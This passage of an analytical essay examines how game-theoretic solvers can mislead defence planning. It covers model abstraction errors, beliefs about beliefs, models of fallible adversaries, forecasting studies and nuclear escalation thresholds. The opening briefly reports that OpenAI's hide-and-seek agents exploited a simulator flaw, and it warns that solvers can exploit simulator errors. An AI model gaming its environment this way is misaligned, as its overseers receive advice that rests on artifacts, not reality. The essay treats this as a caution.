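Self-play finds such loopholes too. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters out of the boxes. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulator let them move a box while standing on it. The researchers had not foreseen this, but they could see it by watching the games. A similar trick would be much harder to spot in a table of average results from a simulated air campaign.

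In a two-sided game, the solver also finds enemy strategies that exploit errors in the simulator. It might therefore recommend an expensive defence against an attack that could never happen in reality.

### More detail can make the advice worse

Adding detail to a simplified game can make its solution worse in the full game. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed this in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, using a poker game small enough to solve exactly. The deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting. The researchers solved simplified versions of the game and calculated how exploitable each solution was in the full one, in thousandths of a bet per hand.

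In one version of the model, both players know whether they hold a king and whether the shared card matches their own, but can't otherwise tell a jack from a queen, and the solution has an exploitability of 272. If both players can tell all three cards apart, the model is closer to the real game, but the exploitability rises to 360. Waugh and colleagues found that even the best equilibrium in the more detailed version had an exploitability of 358, so the solver's choice of equilibrium doesn't explain the rise.

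Adding bet sizes had an equally uneven effect. When the only bet allowed was all of a player's chips, exploitability was 238. Also allowing a bet the size of the pot raised it to 373, and adding two more sizes cut it to 94.

Waugh and colleagues explain the effect with a small zero-sum game. The planner chooses a row and wants a high number, while the rival chooses a column and wants a low one.

| | a | b | c | d |
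|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose a model includes only the planner's move B and the rival's move c. B earns 5 in the model and at least 5 in the full game. The analysts then improve the model by adding the planner's move A. The solver switches to A, which earns 8 against c, but the real rival can respond with d, which the model still omits, and hold the planner to zero.

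The same thing could happen in a weapons budget. Let A be a new weapon and d its countermeasure. If a study includes the weapon but not the countermeasure, the weapon will appear to be worth 3, the difference between 8 and 5. In the full game, the planner does best by using the weapon one time in nine, which raises the guaranteed payoff from 5 to 5.33. The weapon is worth 0.33, and a planner who relied on it entirely would be worse off than without it.

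Adding another of the rival's moves to the model can also make the solution worse. If the model includes both of the planner's moves but only a and b for the rival, any plan that uses B at least 5/8 of the time is a solution. These solutions include the best plan for the full game, and all of them guarantee at least 3.75 in that game. When c is added, the only solution uses B 6/11 of the time and guarantees only 3.27 in the full game, where the rival also has d.

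Waugh and colleagues proved that giving the planner more detail never increases exploitability if the modelled rival already has all the moves and information of the real one. The planner is then choosing from a larger set of plans, each tested against every possible reply. In their poker game, exploitability was 55 with a full model of the opponent and a simplified view for the player, and 491 with the reverse. A defence ministry knows its own forces much better than its rival's, so its models will tend to represent its own side in detail and simplify the rival.

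Extra detail often does help. In the annual computer poker competitions of the time, the program that had solved the largest simplified game usually won. But researchers could measure these effects only because they could compare against the full game, which nobody has for a future war. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) still evaluates a simplified game by computing an exact best response in the full one. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) does the same for a program that learns its own model of a game. Solving that entire model sometimes gave a worse strategy than looking a few moves ahead and estimating the rest, mainly where the model was poor.

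### Beliefs about beliefs

A game also specifies what the players believe about each other. Analysts usually assume that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that behaviour can change completely if this chain stops, even after many steps.

Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, describe two generals on separate hills. An attack succeeds only if the enemy is unprepared and both generals join in. Each general gains 1 from a successful attack, loses a large amount, say 10, by joining a failed one, and gets 0 by staying put. The enemy is prepared 10% of the time, and only the first general learns whether it is. If it is unprepared, the first general sends a messenger, the second sends back a confirmation, the first confirms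 the confirmation, and so on. Each messenger has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

1. If the second general hears nothing, the enemy is probably prepared (the chance is 92%), so the second general stays put.
2. If the first general sends a message and gets no reply, either the message or the reply went missing. The chance that it was the message is just over 50%, and in that case the second general will stay put. Attacking would lose at least 4.5 on average, so the first general stays put too.
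3. If the second general receives one message but no further confirmation, the same reasoning applies. It then applies to the first general after one confirmation, and so on up the chain.

When the enemy is unprepared, an average of 99 messages get through, yet the generals never attack. They could do much better by obeying a fixed order under which the first attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared and the second attacks after receiving a single message. They would then attack together in 99% of those cases. But a first general who had received no reply would prefer to disobey.

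Morris and Shin explain that the generals need only common p-belief, not complete certainty. This means that each believes the enemy is unprepared with probability at least p, each believes with probability at least p that the other believes this, and so on. With these payoffs, a general will attack only if at least 91% sure that the other will. The messages never create that much confidence, because the last general to receive one is always about 50% sure that the other received the reply.

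Pre-emptive war has a similar structure. Each side might prefer to wait if it expects the other to wait, and to strike if it expects the other to strike. In the arms-race model discussed earlier, fear spreads from a few aggressive governments to ordinary ones in much the same way.

Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* proved a far more general result about rationalizable moves. These are the moves left after removing every move that is not a best reply to any belief about the other players, then repeating the process with the remaining moves until no more can be removed.

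In one of their examples, two players each gain 0.4 by attacking together, lose 0.6 by attacking alone, and get 0 by staying put. Both moves are rationalizable, because each player wants to do what the other does. Suppose the players exchange messages as before, but half get lost. In one version, the players initially thought they might each lose 0.4 from a joint attack instead, and neither ever attacks. In another, they initially thought they might each gain 1.2, and both always attack. After 20 messages, the players in both versions know the true payoffs, know that the other knows them, and so on for about 20 levels. An analyst who questioned them about all those levels could not tell which version they were in.

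The theorem extends this to any game with finitely many players and moves. For any rationalizable move in a finite model, there is another model in which that move is the only rationalizable one and the players' beliefs are almost identical to those in the original for as many levels as you like. The proof requires "richness", meaning that for every move, some conceivable payoffs would make it the best choice whatever the others did. Weinstein and Yildiz extended the result to repeated games in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, so the problem remains even when two rivals deal with each other over a long period.

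An analyst who knows the players' beliefs only up to some level can therefore rely only on predictions that hold for every rationalizable move. In the crisis game, standing firm and yielding are rationalizable for each side, so the analyst cannot reliably predict who will yield.

Penta (2013) objected that this test is often too demanding, because the richness condition in effect drops every shared assumption about payoffs. In the crisis game, the condition requires governments to find it conceivable, at some remote level, that one of them would rather fight a nuclear war than back down. Analysts would disagree about whether to accept that requirement.

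Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, set a milder test, in which the payoffs are almost certainly those in the model. Some games still fail, because a tiny chance of different payoffs means that players never use the only equilibrium. But leaving aside ties, a game with two players and two moves each always has exactly one robust equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium of the two-target game passes the test, while the crisis game is a tie because its two pure equilibria are mirror images. Morris and Ui (2020), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, study models that already contain hidden information, where the natural prediction is a set of equilibria.

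Advice from solving a zero-sum game is much less vulnerable to errors about beliefs, because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker believes. Advice on deterrence has no such guarantee, because deterrence works by changing what the rival believes.

### Error bounds, ranges and many runs

Several methods can reduce specification error or limit its effects. In *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, Kroer and Sandholm use the differences in payoffs and probabilities between a simplified game and the original to calculate a limit on how much a player can lose by using the simplified game's strategy in the original. Their results cover games with any number of players, zero-sum or not, and both approximate and exact solutions.

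Their most general formula for the error depends on the strategy chosen, so an analyst can apply it only after choosing one. Error limits that can be used in advance require, roughly, that the opponent's choices have the same effect on all the situations that the model merges. The best practical methods of simplifying poker don't meet the usual form of this requirement.

Kroer and Sandholm show why some such condition is necessary. In one zero-sum example, the model merges two situations that a player could tell apart in the full game. Every payoff in the model is exact, but the opponent plays so that "left" is the better answer in one situation and "right" in the other. A player who can't distinguish them has to guess, and loses half a point in a game where no payoff is larger than 1. A defence ministry could use error bounds to compare a quick campaign model with a detailed simulator, but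 the bounds would not measure how far the simulator is from a real war.

When analysts are unsure of the payoffs, they can plan for a range of values. In 2006, Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed a theory of robust games, in which each player knows only the range of possible payoffs and prepares for the worst of them. They proved that such games have an equilibrium if the ranges are bounded and there are finitely many players and moves. The table shows three plans for a defender who knows only that the second target is worth between 1 and 2.

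| Probability of guarding the first target | Expected loss if the second target is worth 1 | Expected loss if it is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 69% | 0.93 | 1.38 |
| 60% | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The 60% plan is robust but gives up 0.45 if the low value is correct. The 69% plan is a compromise, and its loss is never more than 0.18 above that of the best plan for the actual value. The choice between them depends on how much the defender fears the worst case, so mathematics can't determine it.

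From the 1990s onwards, Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, applied a similar idea to whole models. Defence studies often start from a standard scenario and vary one assumption at a time. In his "exploratory analysis", analysts vary all the main assumptions together, look for combinations in which a plan fails, and favour forces that do tolerably well across most combinations. This requires running a model many times, so Davis recommended exploring with simple models and using detailed ones to check and inform them.

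Game solvers are well suited to testing many uncertain inputs because they are fast. McCarthy and colleagues note that a combat simulation takes months to set up and tests one plan at a time. Trying every combination of ten uncertain inputs at three values each would require 59,049 runs of a game solver. At the speed they reached for Isthia, that would take 16 years on one processor core but about six days on 1,000 cores.

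Exploratory analysis can catch more kinds of error than the other methods. Analysts can add a third country, let the attacker see the defender's layout, or allow paratroops to bypass an objective, and then solve the game again. They can also test a plan in a second simulator that another team built independently. A plan that exploits a flaw in the first simulator will probably fail in the second. Each side's beliefs about the other's beliefs are harder to explore, because Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem allows for versions of the game that differ only at levels of belief nobody can observe.

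### Moves nobody listed

None of these methods can account for a move that nobody has put into any version of the model. If analysts know only columns a, b and c of the four-column game, those numbers don't limit what the planner might get against d. Worst-case planning covers only the worst of the listed cases. An analyst can say only that an extra move never hurts the rival in a zero-sum game, so leaving one out may make the plan look better than it is, but never worse.

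Training a program to attack the plan doesn't solve this either. The programs that beat KataGo found sequences its developers had not foreseen, but every move was legal in Go. Schelling once remarked that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to them.

Leaving even a familiar move out of a model can change the game's solution. *Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder* (Garg, 2026) turns the strategist Herman Kahn's ladder of escalation into a counting game. Two sides take turns climbing between one and m rungs, and the side that crosses the nuclear threshold loses. If m is 2, a side that has to move when one rung remains must cross the threshold. A side that moves when four remain can leave only three or two, and the other side can then leave one. Four is therefore a losing position, and so are seven and ten.

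The side to move loses if the number of remaining rungs leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by m + 1. On a ten-rung ladder with m = 2, whoever escalates first will eventually have to cross the threshold if the other side plays well. With an eleventh rung, whoever escalates first can win by playing well. Garg concludes that giving leaders more intermediate options may make peace either more or less stable.

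This result depends on the rule that each side must escalate on its turn. If waiting were allowed, a side one rung from the threshold would wait, and neither side would ever have to cross it. Garg justifies the rule on the grounds that backing down is politically damaging, but says that allowing de-escalation, which would let a crisis continue indefinitely, would be more realistic. Garg also acknowledges that the model has no payoffs and that the permitted steps are assumptions, and calls the results "structural, not predictive".

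A less obvious problem with the version with two simultaneous crises is that the first side to use nuclear weapons can win. Garg calculates that when each crisis is one rung from the threshold, the side to move wins by crossing it in one crisis and forcing the other side to cross it in the second. This happens because the rules make the last side to cross the loser. If the first side to cross lost, as on a single ladder, the side to move would lose.

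Garg also takes the lack of a comparable formula for three players as support for the view that a three-way nuclear rivalry is "plausibly less stable" than a two-way one. But the missing formula shows only that the game is harder to analyse. A planner can spot both problems because the paper sets out its rules and omissions in a few pages. Analysts who deliver a solver's recommendation could likewise list the moves they allowed and say where the payoffs came from.

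## Modelling the adversary

A model with the right moves also needs to specify how the adversary will choose among them. Analysts can assume that the adversary plays an equilibrium strategy, or they can try to predict what this particular adversary will do. In a zero-sum game the equilibrium assumption is safe, but it may miss an opportunity. For example, if the attacker in the two-target game always goes to the first target, the defender could leave the guard there permanently.

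In deterrence it isn't safe to assume equilibrium play. In the mixed equilibrium of the crisis game, each side's probability of standing firm depends on the other side's payoffs, so a state's plan already relies on a guess about what its rival values. The state's best move also depends on what the rival will actually do. A state that puts the chance of the rival standing firm at 5% will stand firm itself and expect to gain 0.45. If the chance is really 20%, it will lose 1.2 on average, when yielding would have lost only 0.2. Yielding guarantees a loss of no more than 1, but a government that wants to do better than that guarantee has to predict its rival.

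Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, defends game theory against the charge that real leaders aren't rational enough for it. He argues that utilities represent the player's own preferences, so a wrong prediction may come from the analyst's assumptions about those preferences rather than from the theory. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is little help to a state that doesn't know its rival's preferences. If the rival's loss from war were only 0.5 instead of 10, standing firm would be its best move whatever the state did, and the threat of war would no longer deter it.

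Cummings's *'People, ideas, machines' II* quotes the American strategist Keith Payne at length on a related distinction, between rational and reasonable leaders. A rational leader picks actions that serve their own goals, and a reasonable leader also has goals that the observer shares or at least understands. Payne thinks few leaders in history have been irrational but many have been unreasonable, and that officials who confuse rationality with reasonableness expect a rational enemy to want what they would want.

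### Quantal response

Quantal response is a standard way to model an opponent who makes mistakes. It assumes that people usually choose better moves over worse ones, and that the more a mistake would cost them, the less often they make it. The probability of choosing move i is

qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ)

where Uᵢ is the expected payoff of that move and λ measures how strongly the player responds to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best reply.

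Under the 3/4 plan, both targets are worth 0.75 to the attacker, who therefore attacks each half the time, whatever λ is. If the defender believes that λ is 1, the best plan is to guard the first target 88% of the time. Attacking the first target then gains only 0.36, compared with 0.88 for the second, but an attacker with λ = 1 still chooses the first 37% of the time. The expected loss falls from 0.75 to 0.69. If the attacker in fact makes no mistakes, the loss rises to 0.88. The new plan is better than the 3/4 plan only if the attacker chooses the first target more than a quarter of the time.

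### Protection against a wrong prediction

In 2007 Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The program solves a version of the game in which the opponent follows the predicted strategy with probability w and otherwise plays as well as it can. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when w = 0 and the best reply to the predicted strategy when w = 1. The researchers proved that, for values in between, no other strategy that is equally or less exploitable does better against the predicted opponent.

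Suppose the defender suspects that the attacker always hits the first target. Guarding it 85% of the time instead of 75% cuts the expected loss from 0.75 to 0.45 if the suspicion is right, and raises it to at most 0.85 if it is wrong. The possible reduction is three times the possible increase, so the change is worthwhile if the defender is more than 25% sure. Johanson and Bowling later made the weight given to a prediction depend on the evidence for it. Their program relies on the prediction in situations where it has a lot of data on the opponent's actions, and stays close to equilibrium where it has little.

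Ganzfried and Sandholm studied a stricter kind of safe exploitation, in which a player risks only what it has gained from the opponent's earlier mistakes. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game hits an extra target worth 0.5, which the defender never guards. The defender has then lost 0.25 less than equilibrium play allows, enough to risk posting the guard at the first target for the whole next round. Even if the attacker then hits the second target for 1, the defender loses 1.5 over the two rounds, no more than equilibrium play allows.

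This method requires repeated rounds and a game in which some mistakes lower the opponent's payoff against equilibrium play. The original two-target game has no such mistakes. Both methods also measure safety relative to the value of a zero-sum game. In the crisis game, the corresponding baseline is the loss of 1 from yielding, and a state that risks more than that and ends up in a nuclear war can't make up the loss in the next round.

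### Airport and harbour patrols

Police and coast guards have used models of the adversary in practice. ARMOR, a program that schedules security at Los Angeles International Airport, went into service in August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how it randomises vehicle checkpoints and the routes of dog patrols, while letting officers override the schedule. ARMOR uses a Stackelberg model with the police as the leader. The attacker may be one of several types, each with its own payoffs and probability, but every type picks its best target without error.

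The US Coast Guard began using PROTECT to schedule patrols in the port of Boston in April 2011. The system assumed a quantal-response attacker instead of a perfectly rational one. An, Shieh and colleagues (*PROTECT*, 2012) believed this was the first use of quantal response in a real security system. Hired risk analysts valued each target by the economic damage and casualties an attack could cause. The designers assumed a zero-sum game for simplicity, although earlier systems had allowed for an attacker who might welcome the publicity from a failed attack.

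The case for modelling the attacker as fallible comes mainly from experiments. In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) built an online game based on the airport's eight terminals. Paid players chose one of eight gates to attack, knowing that guards stood at three of them. They could see each gate's reward, penalty and probability of having a guard. At one gate, for example, a successful attack earned 8 points, a failed one lost 3, and the chance of a guard was 59%, so attacking it was worth about 1.5 points on average.

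The new behavioural models fitted the players' choices better than the assumption of perfect rationality did. Defences designed for a quantal-response attacker did significantly better than defences produced by COBRA, previously the most successful method against human players. Yang and colleagues found that in some games it helped to assume that players are drawn to the least protected gate, even when another gate is worth more.

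A method that made no prediction of the attacker's choices then outperformed quantal response. In these games a mistake by the attacker can hurt the defender, because the two sides may value targets differently, and the new method limited that harm. A better behavioural model later beat it in experiments with more than 500 people. Security and intelligence experts who played the attacker chose more rationally than the online players, but planning for their mistakes still worked better than assuming they would make none. Predicting the attacker's behaviour can therefore be worthwhile when there are enough games to learn from.

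There is less evidence from the field. An and colleagues compared PROTECT's schedules with schedules people had drawn up, and had mock attackers assess the patrols before and after PROTECT was introduced. The mock attackers judged that deterrence had improved, and the Coast Guard called the deployment a success. In simulations, PROTECT also handled errors in the payoffs, the attacker's surveillance and the patrols better than a model that assumes a perfectly rational attacker. But neither the online players nor the mock attackers were terrorists choosing a target, and real attacks on any one port are too rare to show whether the model predicts them.

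An adversary is easier to model in patrol scheduling than in nuclear deterrence. Patrols go out every day, and an attacker can watch them for weeks, so it is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the odds. If a schedule turns out badly, the Coast Guard can change it, and the worst outcome is one successful attack. A nuclear power's rival can't estimate the probability of retaliation by watching it happen repeatedly. It has to infer the probability from statements, exercises and weapons, and the government making the threat may not know what it would do.

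### Game theorists against role-players

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested whether game theorists can predict what people in real conflicts will decide. Participants read disguised descriptions of six past conflicts and chose the most likely decision from a list. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts, and students and others with no special knowledge made 207 using their own judgement. Another 933 people, mostly students, acted out the conflicts in groups, and each group's decision counted as its forecast. The game theorists' forecasts were right 37% of the time, compared with 28% for unaided judgement, 64% for role-play and an expected 27% for random guessing.

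*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) drops one of the original six conflicts, in which the parties did not interact, and adds three of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
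|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
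| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did no better than the students who used their own judgement, and neither experience nor extra time on the problem helped them. Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen only one time in 256 if the two methods were equally good. The most common role-play outcome was correct in seven conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was correct in three. Green had also asked 77 people how accurate they expected each method to be, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

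The results are less discouraging in the case closest to deterrence. In 1975 Iraq and Syria massed troops on their border after Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates, and Iraq threatened to bomb the dam. Six of the eight game theorists correctly predicted that Syria would release more water, as did nine of the ten role-play groups. With so few forecasts, that difference could easily be luck.

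Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the original design had favoured the game theorists, who chose to take part and knew that Green would publish their names. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since he had pioneered the research on role-playing and had told Green before peer review that the journal would accept his paper if he answered reviewers' concerns reasonably. Armstrong was also the first to leave out the conflict without interaction, a drug company's decision about one of its products. The game theorists had scored 84% on it and the role-players 76%. Without it, the game theorists' average fell from 37% to 28%. Armstrong had already recommended role-play specifically for conflicts in which parties interact, which gave him a reason to exclude this one, but he excluded it after seeing the results.

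Other commentators questioned what the study had measured. According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), the economist Gary Bolton objected that designing a good role-play already requires some game theory. George Wright thought game theory was better suited to markets and laboratory games than to one-off conflicts. Erev, Roth and colleagues have argued that a single well-chosen example can refute a theory but is a poor measure of its usefulness. They prefer to measure usefulness by how many observations of actual behaviour it would take to predict as well as the theory does. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that the commentators' concerns did not threaten his conclusion.

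The most serious difficulty is that the game theorists may not have used much game theory. Five economics students rated the explanations from the first study, and the average score for applying game theory was 2.2 out of 10. Green acknowledged having no evidence that anyone built a formal model. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the people who would specify a game than about the programs that would solve it. A solver still needs those people to turn a few pages about Iraq and Syria into moves and payoffs.

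Expertise in conflict did not fix the problem either. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003) found that specialists using unaided judgement forecast correctly about a third of the time. Asking them to list similar past conflicts and compare the outcomes raised their accuracy to 45%.

### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, reports much better results from a formal model. Specialists list everyone with a stake in a decision. They place each participant's preferred outcome on a numerical scale and estimate how much influence each participant has and how much each cares about the decision. The model then simulates rounds of bargaining in which the participants challenge one another and shift their positions.

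The forecast starts with a weighted vote. Suppose three factions want outcomes of 20, 50 and 90 on a scale of 100, and multiplying influence by concern gives them weights of 30, 36 and 48. The weighted median is 50, because neither the faction below it nor the one above it has half the total weight. The bargaining rounds may then move the forecast up or down.

Bueno de Mesquita's supporters often cite an accuracy of about 90%. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, who reported in 1995 that the agency had used the method on many issues and found it right about that often. But Feder gave a similar figure for the agency's ordinary analysis. The model was more precise, predicting the exact outcome about twice as often. This is a real advantage, because a vague forecast is easier to get right, but it is much smaller than the advantage over chance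 that the 90% figure suggests.

An independent test published in 2006 was less favourable. Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and colleagues compared models on 162 disputed issues in European Union legislation, using specialists' estimates as inputs. A version of Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model did worse than a weighted average of the participants' positions, which would give 59 in the example above. The specialists' estimates evidently contained most of the useful information. Many of Bueno de Mesquita's other forecasts were for private clients, so outsiders can't count the failures. In 2011, Australian defence researchers rebuilt the model from his publications and had to work out details he had left unclear.

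The method is also better suited to legislation than to a nuclear crisis. European governments state their positions before they bargain, and specialists can ask the negotiators about them. In a crisis, a leader may not have settled on a position, and one who has settled on one has good reason to hide it.

### What Soviet officials said afterwards

The end of the Cold War gave American analysts a rare chance to check their picture of an adversary. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compares American intelligence estimates with interviews that Hines and his colleagues conducted with former Soviet officers, weapons designers and officials. Hines led the research for BDM, a Pentagon contractor. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the BDM study 14 years after its completion, in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence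 Failure*.

The study concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how thoroughly nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders. A 1968 study by the Soviet Defence Ministry had found that the country could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. At a 1972 exercise, officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. According to a general who was present, Brezhnev trembled when they asked him to press a button, and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise.

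Almost all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They based this belief partly on the poor protection of American missile silos, which stood close together and near their control centres. Soviet commanders reasoned that weapons so easy to destroy must be meant for use before an attack arrived. American officials saw the silos' poor protection as a weakness and hoped to correct it by hiding the MX missiles among shelters. A solver given American payoffs for both sides would have had no basis for treating the silos as a threat.

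The analysts also misjudged a possible Soviet move. American officials came to think the Soviets were unlikely to pre-empt an attack by striking first once they saw one being prepared. Pre-emption was never official Soviet doctrine, and Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin opposed it, but it remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. In a crisis, an American president might therefore have put forces on alert as a warning without realising that the alert could provoke a strike. American war plans also contained a pre-emptive option.

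Another mistake was to treat the Soviet state as a single player. Hines and his colleagues concluded that the arms industry strongly influenced a declining Brezhnev and delivered more missiles than the armed forces requested. American analysts took the extra missiles as a sign of aggressive aims. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored their study, was not entirely convinced that industry had decided the numbers.

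Some American assumptions about the Soviets held up. The former US officials the researchers interviewed generally agreed that the Soviets believed in deterrence, avoided risk and did not think a nuclear war could be won. Former defence secretary James Schlesinger also knew that the Soviets doubted a nuclear war could stay limited, and he thought plans for limited American strikes would deter them because of that doubt.

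Interviews also have weaknesses, because memories fade and retired officers have reason to describe their plans as defensive. The witnesses disagreed about basic facts, including whether the Soviet Union had ever deployed a system that could launch missiles automatically after an attack. Cummings writes that the Soviets planned to use nuclear weapons early and heavily in many scenarios, including a conventional war in Europe. But Burr and Savranskaya report a policy of no first use from the mid-1970s and a preference for winning in Europe with conventional forces, although the Kremlin also ordered plans for tactical nuclear weapons. Historians still haven't settled what the Soviets intended, so an analyst in the 1970s could hardly have written down Soviet payoffs with confidence.

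### Fitting a model of a leader

An analyst would need a value for λ to use quantal response for a nuclear crisis. Suppose a rival would gain 10 from seizing a territory and lose 100 to retaliation, which it thinks has a 20% chance of happening. Seizing the territory is worth −10 on average, so a rival that made no mistakes would never do it. A quantal-response rival would do it 27% of the time if λ were 0.1, and 0.7% of the time if λ were 0.5.

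A government couldn't reliably use past crises to tell these rivals apart. Five crises in a row would pass without an attack 21% of the time with the first rival and 97% of the time with the second. Even if the risk of attack in each crisis were 0.7%, there would be about an even chance of 100 crises in a row passing peacefully. A government would want to know whether the risk is that high or practically zero. The calculation also treats crises as repetitions of one experiment, but real ones involve different leaders, stakes and weapons.

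Researchers can get more data from substitutes, such as students, military officers or historians playing the rival. Green's results suggest that role-play captures something that solitary analysis misses. But none of the conflicts he studied involved nuclear weapons, and players know that they won't face the consequences of a real war. Language models cost less than human players, though Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that they can play a wargame as people would. Researchers can check a substitute against real decisions in pay disputes, as Green did, but they have no real decision to launch nuclear missiles to check it against.

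Lack of feedback also limits how well experts can learn to predict such decisions. Fergus Bolger and George Wright reviewed 20 studies of expert judgement and found good performance in only six, on tasks such as forecasting the weather and setting odds on horse races. They attributed the difference largely to whether experts were working in their own field and whether the task let them learn good judgement. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but the BDM researchers began to hear the Soviet side only in the last days of the Soviet Union, up to 25 years after the events.

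A rival that knows it is being studied may also act to mislead its opponent. In the two-target game, an attacker could hit the first target every time until the defender moved the guard there for good, and then switch to the second. A government could likewise back down in several minor disputes to encourage its opponent to stand firm in an important one.

Analysts can still learn a good deal about a rival's weapons, warning systems and launch procedures, and use those facts to rule out some models. Where the facts don't settle which model is right, they can calculate how different the rival would have to be for the advice to change. In the crisis game, the state should stand firm only if it thinks the chance that the rival will stand firm is below 10%. A leader can ask people who know the rival whether the chance is that low, and their disagreement will be a better guide to the risk than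 a single estimate of λ.

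## Whether the advice pushes states towards escalation

Whether a rival attacks depends partly on what it fears, and a state's own plans and arms purchases can add to that fear. Advice that works well against the rival's current behaviour may therefore make the rival more dangerous.

### Waiting or striking

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis, and each must decide whether to wait or strike. If both wait, the crisis passes and neither loses anything. If one strikes while the other waits, the attacker loses 5 to retaliation from the surviving weapons and the other loses 10. If both strike, each loses 8. The state's payoff comes first in the table.

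| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0, 0 | −10, −5 |
| State strikes | −5, −10 | −8, −8 |

Neither side can gain from war. Unlike in the crisis game, each side wants to match what the other does, so it is an equilibrium for both to wait and also for both to strike.

Let p be the probability that the rival will strike. Waiting is worth −10p to the state, and striking is worth −5(1 − p) − 8p, or −5 − 3p. Striking is better if p is more than 5/7, or about 71%. In general, let a be the cost of striking a side that waits, b the cost to each side when both strike, and L the loss from waiting while the other strikes. A side then strikes if it puts the chance of the other striking above

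a / (a + L − b)

A solver can't show the two sides which equilibrium they are in. If both use regret matching, they settle on waiting when they start with a 50% chance of striking, but on striking when they start at 80%.

### How a purchase changes the threshold

Now suppose the state buys more accurate missiles, and a rival that waited would lose 14 instead of 10 to a surprise strike. The rival's threshold falls from 71% to about 45% (5/11). Its aims have not changed, but it now needs much less evidence of an attack before striking first.

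A zero-sum simulator would not show this. Suppose analysts score each outcome by the rival's loss minus the state's own. The purchase raises the score of a surprise strike by the state from 5 to 9 and changes no other score, so a simulator that plays out the strike records the purchase as pure gain. A zero-sum solver would give even worse advice. With these scores, striking scores better than waiting whatever the other side does, so the solver would recommend striking to both sides, and each would lose 8 when it could have lost nothing.

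Other purchases have the opposite effect. Each row of the next table changes one number in the original game.

| Purchase | Change in the game | Rival's threshold | State's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71% | 71% |
| More accurate missiles | A waiting rival loses 14 to a strike | 45% | 71% |
| More missile submarines | The rival loses 9 by striking a waiting state | 82% | 71% |
| Stronger shelters for weapons and leaders | A waiting state loses 6 to a strike | 71% | Never strikes |

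The missiles and the submarines each add 4 to the rival's loss in one outcome, but the missiles make the rival quicker to strike and the submarines make it slower. With stronger shelters, the state would lose less by riding out an attack it knew was coming than by striking as well, so it would never have a reason to strike out of fear, and a rival that understood this would also have less to fear.

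A budget study could report these thresholds beside the expected loss for each purchase. The exact percentages would depend on guesses about the rival's losses, but it is easier to judge whether a purchase would raise or lower a threshold. The 50 MX missiles that the United States put in existing silos probably lowered the Soviet threshold, both because they were accurate and because they were easy to destroy.

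### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling gave this problem its usual name, the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

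Fear doesn't always reinforce itself in this way. If each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, both are far below the 71% threshold. Each can work out that the other will wait, so the fear stays at 10%. It grows only if something, such as a false alarm, pushes one side over its threshold.

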